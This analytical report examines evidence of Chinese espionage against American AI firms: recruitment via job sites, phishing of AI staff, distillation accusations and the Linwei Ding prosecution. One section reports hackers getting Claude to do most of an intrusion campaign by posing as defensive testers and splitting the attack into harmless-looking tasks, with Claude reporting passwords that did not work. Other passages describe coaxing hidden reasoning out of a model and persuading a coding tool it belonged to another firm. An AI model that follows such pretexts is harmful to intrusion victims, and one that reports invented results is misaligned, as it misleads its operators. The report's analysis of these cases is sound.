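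The same five countries' services were more specific in the Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, published on 3 June 2026. It describes how Chinese military intelligence officers pose as consultants or recruiters and advertise for foreign-policy and defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank applicants by likely access to secrets and ask promising ones for a trial report, perhaps on trade or Indo-Pacific security. The officers then say that the client needs more privileged material, move the conversation to an encrypted app and pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report.

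This was the alliance's first joint bulletin of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network. The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, some of whom faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances, but do not name them. The description of the method is still useful because people who receive such an offer can recognise it.

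The bulletin is weak evidence about AI companies. It mainly covers officials, soldiers and people around them, such as academics and journalists, and does not mention AI developers. According to *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), a release from Canada's intelligence service (CSIS), the recruiters want military, political and economic intelligence. The same method would probably work on an AI engineer who takes paid consulting calls, but that is an inference, not something the agencies reported.

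Two congressional hearings that summer dealt more directly with AI. In June David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House committee on China that Beijing was running a campaign of hacking, human spying, academic collaboration and investment. John Yang, of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", as reported by Magnier (2026) in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. The witnesses and lawmakers who objected to broad measures accepted that Chinese espionage was aggressive, but they opposed responses that treated students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects.

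On 21 July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was doing too little to protect AI laboratories. Frank Cilluffo, who had worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that anyone in China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies after 2001. These expert opinions about China's motive and US readiness deserve some weight. But the testimony reported in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) includes no new case of a spy at an AI laboratory, despite the headline.

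Feith, a later witness before the same committee, went much further. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* asked members to imagine a crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese drones attack American bomber bases, sabotaged data centres destabilise the power grid, and China's army disables US forces with the help of a stolen frontier model. Feith added that "pieces of each" scenario had already happened. But the examples given for the stolen model are Linwei Ding's conviction and distillation, neither of which involved stealing a model's weights. Kaufmann lists assuming the worst on several unrelated questions at once as a sign of threat inflation. Feith's proposals, such as sharing classified threat information with AI companies, would make sense even if such a crisis were unlikely.

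In November 2026 The Korea Daily reported that the United States was warning of a "total mobilization" by China to steal technology. The article is a digest of reports by The Wall Street Journal, CNN and others, not a warning published by an American intelligence agency. It includes a European agency's estimate that China deploys about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That total includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so it is a poor measure of how many spies China has abroad.

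The digest also shows how a figure can grow as people repeat it. In 2023 Wray said that China's government-backed hackers outnumbered the FBI's own cyber agents and analysts by at least 50 to one. The digest reports this as an FBI estimate that they outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by that ratio. That workforce is more than a million people, so the digest's version would mean China has over 50 million government hackers.

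One claim in the digest does concern the transfer of AI research. In September, it says, MI5 revealed that a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have contributed without knowing it. If MI5 is right, the transfer succeeded, though what the institution obtained was academic research it had paid for. The joint American advisory on distillation that same month was easier to test, because the agencies accused six companies by name, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

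### Counting contacts and intrusions

In its 2026 report, the U.S. Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) counted about 2,900 incidents in the 2025 fiscal year in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in the previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to more than 22,000. IANS, an Indian news agency, gives these figures in *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), its summary of a New York Times investigation.

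The agency therefore identified about 13 incidents for every 100 reports, up from about eight. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether staff stopped sending in trivial reports, the agency became better at recognising real incidents, or staff reported less of everything. In the last case, the true number of incidents could have risen faster than the count.

Most suspicious contacts turn out not to be espionage. An agency official said in 2025 that about 30,000 contacts a year yielded 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, according to Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. The official also said the FBI opened an espionage case every 12 hours, but did not say how many involved China.

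The figures cover activity from all foreign countries against contractors and universities cleared for classified work, so they include an AI company only if it holds such a clearance. DCSA lists aeronautic systems and software among the technologies foreigners sought most. Its breakdown of methods is more relevant to AI laboratories, since 21% of the activity involved approaches to experts, including offers of paid consultation, and another 16% used business relationships such as partnerships and suppliers.

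CrowdStrike (2026), an American company that sells protection against hackers, attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector to groups linked to China. In the headline of its announcement, the company said that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build".

The headline goes well beyond what CrowdStrike counted. *China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions* (TechInformed, 2026) reports that the figure covers April 2025 to March 2026 and a sector made up of computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. It would include a break-in at an IT consultancy to reach one of its customers, even if nobody at the consultancy worked on AI. CrowdStrike's analysts were also less certain about motive than the headline suggests. *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (eWeek, 2026) says the activity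 "appears driven by" several interests, including access to customers and intellectual property, with AI capabilities a likely target.

The percentage also excludes criminals, because it is a share of state-sponsored intrusions only. The press release, reproduced in KBI.Media's *CrowdStrike 2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026), attributes 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the same sector to a single North Korean group, whose members use false identities to get remote IT jobs. In an interactive intrusion, a person works inside the victim's system instead of relying on an automated attack. The 58% and 47% must be shares of different totals, because they add up to more than 100%.

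CrowdStrike also says that one Chinese group's password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts, affected more than 340 American organisations. That figure does not show how many accounts the group got into. All these figures depend on what CrowdStrike could see and which attackers it could identify. They support the claim that Chinese state hackers are very active against American technology companies, but they do not show how often those hackers attack AI developers.

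### Phishing attacks on AI staff and experts

The best public evidence of attempts comes from phishing campaigns, which use deceptive messages to get people to open malicious files or give up their passwords. The security company Proofpoint described one in May 2024, and OpenAI described another, against its own employees, that October. Proofpoint described a third in October 2026, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

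| Disclosed | Targets | Method | Basis for attribution | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, by Proofpoint | Fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation | Emails with a technical question about an AI tool and malware in an attached archive | A variant of malware long popular with Chinese-speaking hackers | No reported theft |
| October 2024, by OpenAI | OpenAI employees, at work and personal addresses | Emails from a supposed ChatGPT user with a technical problem, also with malware attached | The same malware, and a group that researchers already suspected of being based in China | OpenAI's filters blocked the messages to work addresses |
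| October 2026, by Proofpoint | Fewer than ten AI policy specialists at think tanks, universities and law firms | Emails in the names of real AI experts, then malware or requests for passwords | The malware, the servers and the choice of targets | No reported theft |

The 2024 disclosures by Proofpoint and OpenAI may describe a single operation, so they should probably not count as separate evidence. The two companies gave the hackers nearly the same name, and the malware and pretext were alike. Neither company established that the Chinese government had ordered the operation. Proofpoint suggested a motive, noting that the emails arrived at about the time of press reports that the United States might restrict Chinese access to American AI.

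The hackers in the 2026 case disguised themselves more carefully. In February they posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist, and invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

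Proofpoint concluded that this group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. A government facing export controls has good reason to want advance notice of them, and spies sought this kind of information long before AI. The campaign is good evidence of Chinese interest in American AI policy if the attribution is right, but it provides little evidence about the security of model weights.

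Proofpoint based its attribution partly on the fact that the targets were people who would interest Chinese spies. That is reasonable alongside the evidence from the malware and servers. But citing the campaign as proof that Chinese spies pursue AI experts is partly circular, because the attribution already relied on who the targets were.

### Chinese hackers using Claude

The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had much more serious results, although the victims were other organisations. Anthropic said it noticed the activity in mid-September and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

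Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data, while people made a handful of decisions for each target. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small number of them. Claude also made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

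Outsiders could verify little of this. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security companies usually share, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, and said little about why it blamed the Chinese state. But the hackers used Anthropic's service, so the company was well placed to see what they did with Claude.

The hackers used Claude as customers, under false pretences, and did not need its weights. If anything, the episode is slight evidence that this group had no stolen model of similar quality, since few spies would choose to work where an American company could watch them. But another group may have stolen a model without sharing it, and running a stolen model takes a lot of hardware. The episode is more informative about the consequences of theft. Anthropic could find the hackers and close their accounts because they were using its servers. It could not have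 done so if they had been running their own copy.

### Reported personal approaches

Some of the newest allegations concern attempts to befriend or seduce AI staff. According to IANS's summary of the New York Times investigation, an engineer in Google's AI division said a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026. She claimed to be from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, which told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

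The engineer spoke anonymously, and the summary does not name the woman or the country she supposedly worked for, or mention any charge against her. The story is therefore, at most, evidence that some foreign service approached the engineer. The Times found that the threat to AI companies came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. The only OpenAI prosecution it described is of a former engineer from Saudi Arabia, who has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations. Prosecutors have not accused him of working for a foreign government.

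A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to someone, had nearly doubled in a year. The summary does not give the starting number. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also issued advice that year, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. People who have just read such advice are more likely to report a stranger's friendliness, so the warnings may explain part of the increase. Some people may also have been too embarrassed to report anything.

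### The allegation about an associate of Nvidia's chief executive

A similar allegation in November 2026 concerned Alice Huang, who had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. She was an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. On 5 November three House committee chairmen described her as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. IANS attributes this belief to US officials. The Korea Daily, citing CNN, reported that American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether she was a formal operative or an ordinary citizen whom the Chinese state had co-opted.

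China's foreign ministry has called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". None of these accounts mentions a charge against her or gives the officials' evidence. The chairmen also cite the press, which in turn cites officials, so what looks like two sources may be only one. Vice President Cheney gave the same impression of two sources in 2002 when he cited a newspaper story, which had come from his own administration, about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

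In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He also said that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, which is a private warning that a foreign intelligence service might be targeting him. His belief does not settle whether she was an agent, since a competent one would have hidden it. His statement about the briefing is easier to test, because the government should know whether it warned him. If it did not, the agencies may have had no suspicions at the time, or may have had them and failed to pass them on.

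A separate allegation is that Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had not believed this either, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Such a diversion would have breached export controls, but it would not show that anyone had stolen secrets from Nvidia or an AI developer.

At the hearing Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected that spies try to influence people as well as collect information from them, and that Huang had been seeing her while lobbying Congress. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange. Gallego offered no evidence that she had influenced Huang, but his point means that she could have been working for Chinese intelligence even if Huang told her nothing confidential.

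## Distillation and the charge of theft

The best-documented accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and does not require breaking into a developer's network. American officials call this theft when Chinese companies do it secretly and on a large scale. The public evidence is much better on how the companies got the answers than on how much the answers helped them.

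### How distillation works

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese companies can get around this ban through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

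The company then sends prompts in bulk, each designed to draw out a particular skill. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

Answers are most valuable for distillation when they include the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working through a problem. Developers often hide this trace. Anthropic said DeepSeek got around that by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

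Finally, the company trains its own model to predict the collected answers, one token at a time. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, follows pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of general text. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts at a task. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. Anthropic said DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader.

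A model trained like this can pick up ways of solving problems, such as how to plan a program or when to use a search tool. It does not acquire the original's weights, and its makers do not learn how the original was built. They also get only part of what the original computes. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible next token. But a paying customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher chose, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

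Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, a distiller needs a good model to start from and the chips and engineers to train it, and ends up with an imitation. Training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the distiller's model worse. The original model's developer can also watch for distillation and close accounts while it is happening. But once the new model exists, the developer has no more control over it than over a stolen copy. Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though their makers could add their own.

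### The accusations

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's best at a reported training cost of about $6 million. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning and opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, then at the White House, spoke of "substantial evidence", but outsiders did not see it.

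DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its web data included some AI-generated text. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve R1. That data did not necessarily come from OpenAI.

The accusations became more frequent and more specific in 2026. The figures for Alibaba come from a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

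| Date | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| 23 April 2026 | White House | Unnamed entities, mainly in China | Tens of thousands of proxies |
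| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts |
| 22 July 2026 | White House | Moonshot AI | No figure |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges |

In its February memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. Seetharaman and Arámburo quote this passage in their Reuters report on the memo.

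Anthropic published more about how it identified the companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. It described these records without publishing them, but it could watch the accounts on its own service, as it could with the hackers who used Claude.

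Distillation is hard to stop partly because each account can look like an ordinary customer's. In the alleged Alibaba campaign, 28.8 million exchanges spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, and they may mistake a large customer for a distiller. The September advisory nevertheless recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them.

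In an April 2026 memo, the White House said the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memo named no companies, but the State Department reportedly told diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. China's foreign ministry called the White House's charge "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by 4o4-ai.

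In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, but did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

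Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the American research institute Ai2, thought Fable had probably had no effect on K3, because the timing was too tight (*How distillation is used today*). His judgement is informed, but he was reasoning from release dates and had not seen Moonshot's traffic. He and Kratsios could both be right if Moonshot collected Fable's answers too late for them to matter much.

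The September advisory gave the most detail. It listed the American models each company had targeted and the skills each wanted, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Alibaba, for example, allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its own models' customer service. MiniMax allegedly tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

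Some of this may not be independent of Anthropic's account, since MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and DeepSeek's request for imagined reasoning both appeared in Anthropic's February post. According to SecureWorld's summary, the advisory also links DeepSeek's campaign to the training of R1 and an earlier model, V3. But several of the American models it lists, including GPT-5, came out after both, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

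A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, Stan reported.

### How much the answers are worth

A rough estimate of the scale can start from the assumption in Lambert's Interconnects article that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. It can also assume that a modern model trains on 15 trillion tokens, about what the developers of several large open-weight models have reported.

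| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.01–0.025% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 0.2–0.6% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 0.9–2.2% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 1.9–4.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the length of an exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 13 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of the training set. The figures cover only exchanges Anthropic detected on its own service, and a company may have used several American models.

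Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so they make a fairer comparison. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. On his assumptions, MiniMax collected 6 to 16 times that amount, and DeepSeek collected less than a fifth of it. Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible. DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies Anthropic accused in February, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

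Even a small amount of data can be valuable, depending on what it contains. Most text on the internet gives people's conclusions without the false starts and corrections that led to them. Reasoning traces include those steps and can teach a model how to approach a kind of problem it has rarely seen. Grades are even more valuable per token, since a score may be only one token long and trainers can use it to decide which of their model's own attempts to reinforce.

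Distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to produce its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from. The investor who writes Interconnected expects that losing access to American models would set some Chinese laboratories back only temporarily.

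The agencies, by contrast, say distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. Just Security supports sanctions against the six, but concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any of them, and that the debate had until then relied on disclosures by the companies the six had targeted. The September advisory added detail about what the Chinese companies collected. To show that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, the agencies would also need evidence of how much worse those companies' models would have been without it.

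### Whether it is theft

It is uncertain whether distillation is legally theft. A distiller obtains answers from a service that sells them, and often pays someone for them. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models, but breaking a company's terms of service is usually a civil matter. Trade secret theft is a crime whether or not a foreign government benefits, but it is unclear whether answers sold to the public can be trade secrets.

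Just Security suggests that the main federal law against hacking may fit better, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions. Even then, prosecutors would have trouble reaching defendants in China. In May 2025, a witness urged Congress to criminalize deliberate distillation that breaches terms of service, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. According to Osmonbekov (2026), American export controls did not cover distillation either.

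Distillation is also common. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and many of the training methods described in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) rely on it. Developers also distill models from other companies and countries. Nvidia built its Nemotron models largely with data from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." American developers had rarely enforced their terms against this sort of use.

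The Trump administration accepts that much distillation is legitimate. Kratsios called it vital to open innovation but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as a distinction between small or authorised projects and large ones that rely on fraudulent accounts or break a company's terms.

Another objection is that American AI companies trained their models on other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and news organisations have sued them for using copyrighted material without permission. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Musk said Anthropic had itself stolen training data.

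Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around deliberate restrictions. It adds that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has a security interest in keeping these capabilities from China's armed forces whether or not American companies behaved well. The last two points may justify government action, but they concern who did the distilling and what might follow, so they do not make distillation a form of theft.

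The argument from fraud and concealment is stronger because it concerns what the companies did. The ban explains some of the concealment, since a Chinese company cannot openly buy access to Claude. An American competitor could open an account in its own name and break only the rule against building a rival model. But the ban does not explain the attempts to extract reasoning that Anthropic hid from all its customers. Lambert, who dislikes the term "distillation attack", would call this behaviour "jailbreaking or abuse". That phrase describes the alleged wrongdoing more accurately than "theft", without implying that distillation in general is wrong.

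Calling distillation theft affects what people think happened. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported on the April memo as if foreigners were breaking into American networks. Readers might reasonably have concluded that someone had copied the models themselves. Developers need different defences against distillation and against the copying of their models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies were also vulnerable to intrusions and insiders, and that some measures against distillation could take resources away from defending against those threats.

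### Companies and the state

The agencies accused six companies, not the Chinese government, of carrying out the campaigns. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) does not make this distinction. The advisory said only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted in Paganini, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, 2026). CyberScoop went a little further, reporting that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

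The Chinese government very likely knew that access to Claude was being resold. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers openly offering it on the shopping site Taobao, as well as on GitHub and Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Officials' failure to stop the trade suggests that they tolerated it, which is a much weaker charge than ordering it.

One of Anthropic's findings does show the state's influence. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid forbidden subjects. Chinese AI companies have to comply with censorship, so such requests are expected from a company preparing a product for the Chinese market and do not suggest that an official told DeepSeek to use Claude.

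The Chinese armed forces may still benefit. Just Security cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But an army can buy a commercial product without having directed how the manufacturer made it, and all six companies had an obvious commercial reason to want better models at lower cost. The agencies may have secret evidence that the companies were directed, but they would probably have alleged this if they had been confident of it, since they were willing to name the companies and the models those companies had targeted.

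## What courts have required as proof of a link to the Chinese state

Prosecutors who charge someone with stealing secrets for a foreign government have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant's lawyers can challenge every step. An intelligence agency can say that a company probably acted with Beijing's knowledge without meeting that standard. In the best-known AI case, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, a jury accepted the government's claim about China in January 2026, but the judge rejected it in August.

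### The two offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes involving trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

| Element | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Trade secret theft (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without permission, or attempting or conspiring to do so | The same |
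| Type of secret | Any trade secret | One related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Intended benefit | Any benefit to a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, which the defendant intends or knows will follow | An economic benefit to anyone except the owner |
| Harm to the owner | No requirement | The defendant intends it or knows it will follow |
| Maximum penalty per count, for an individual | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

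Section 1831 is the simpler offence on paper, since prosecutors need not show that anyone would make money or that the owner would suffer, but the link to a foreign government is hard to prove. A business plan is often enough to show that a thief hoped to profit, but few thieves write down that they hope to help a state.

Theft meant to benefit a "foreign instrumentality" can count as economic espionage. The term covers any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Stealing a paint formula for a state-owned factory can therefore qualify, even if no spies are involved. Stealing chip designs for a private Chinese company qualifies only if the thief also intends to benefit the state or knows that the theft will.

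### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on 21 May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files, including files about Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

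Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

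Ding gave an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, a 7% stake in Zhisuan in return for funding. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. He also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

The indictment's evidence of a link to the state was weaker. One of Ding's presentations quoted Chinese government policies on AI. He prepared an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, saying that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. An internal memo described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. All three dated from November or December 2023, more than six months after the uploads to his first account ended.

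In early December 2023, Google noticed Ding uploading files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed his copies. Meanwhile, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he were there. Google learned of the Beijing pitch only on 29 December, after Ding had resigned. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

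### From four counts to fourteen

In March 2024, a grand jury charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The February 2025 indictment raised this to seven counts, one for each category of secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage.

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. He refused in June 2025, holding that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor the actual disclosure of a secret, and that a benefit can be strategic or reputational. He found the memo about selling to public bodies enough to justify a trial. But he wrote that the government's broader theory, that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state and was not just taking an opportunity it offered, "seems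 dubious" (Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*). Two months before the ruling, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told jurors at the January 2026 trial that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

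In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Three days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made the same claim in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). The verdict did not establish this, even before the judge overturned part of it. The jury had to decide whether Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a Chinese government body, and a person can intend or know that without acting on anyone's behalf.

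### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June Chhabria rejected their argument that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Later that month he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left the question of whether the case was linked to the Chinese government for a separate ruling.

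The dispute was about timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from autumn 2023. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what he did in September or October, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

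Prosecutors said a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government from the start. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state support, and said the download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

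On 20 August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that bad timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

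Some accounts made the ruling sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* said prosecutors had never proved that Ding was working for China, but section 1831 does not require that proof. Chhabria did not rule out that Ding wanted to deal with the state. The espionage counts might have survived if prosecutors had built their case on the December download. Even then, they would have shown only that Ding hoped for government customers and grants, not that the government had sent him.

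### The sentence and the sanctions

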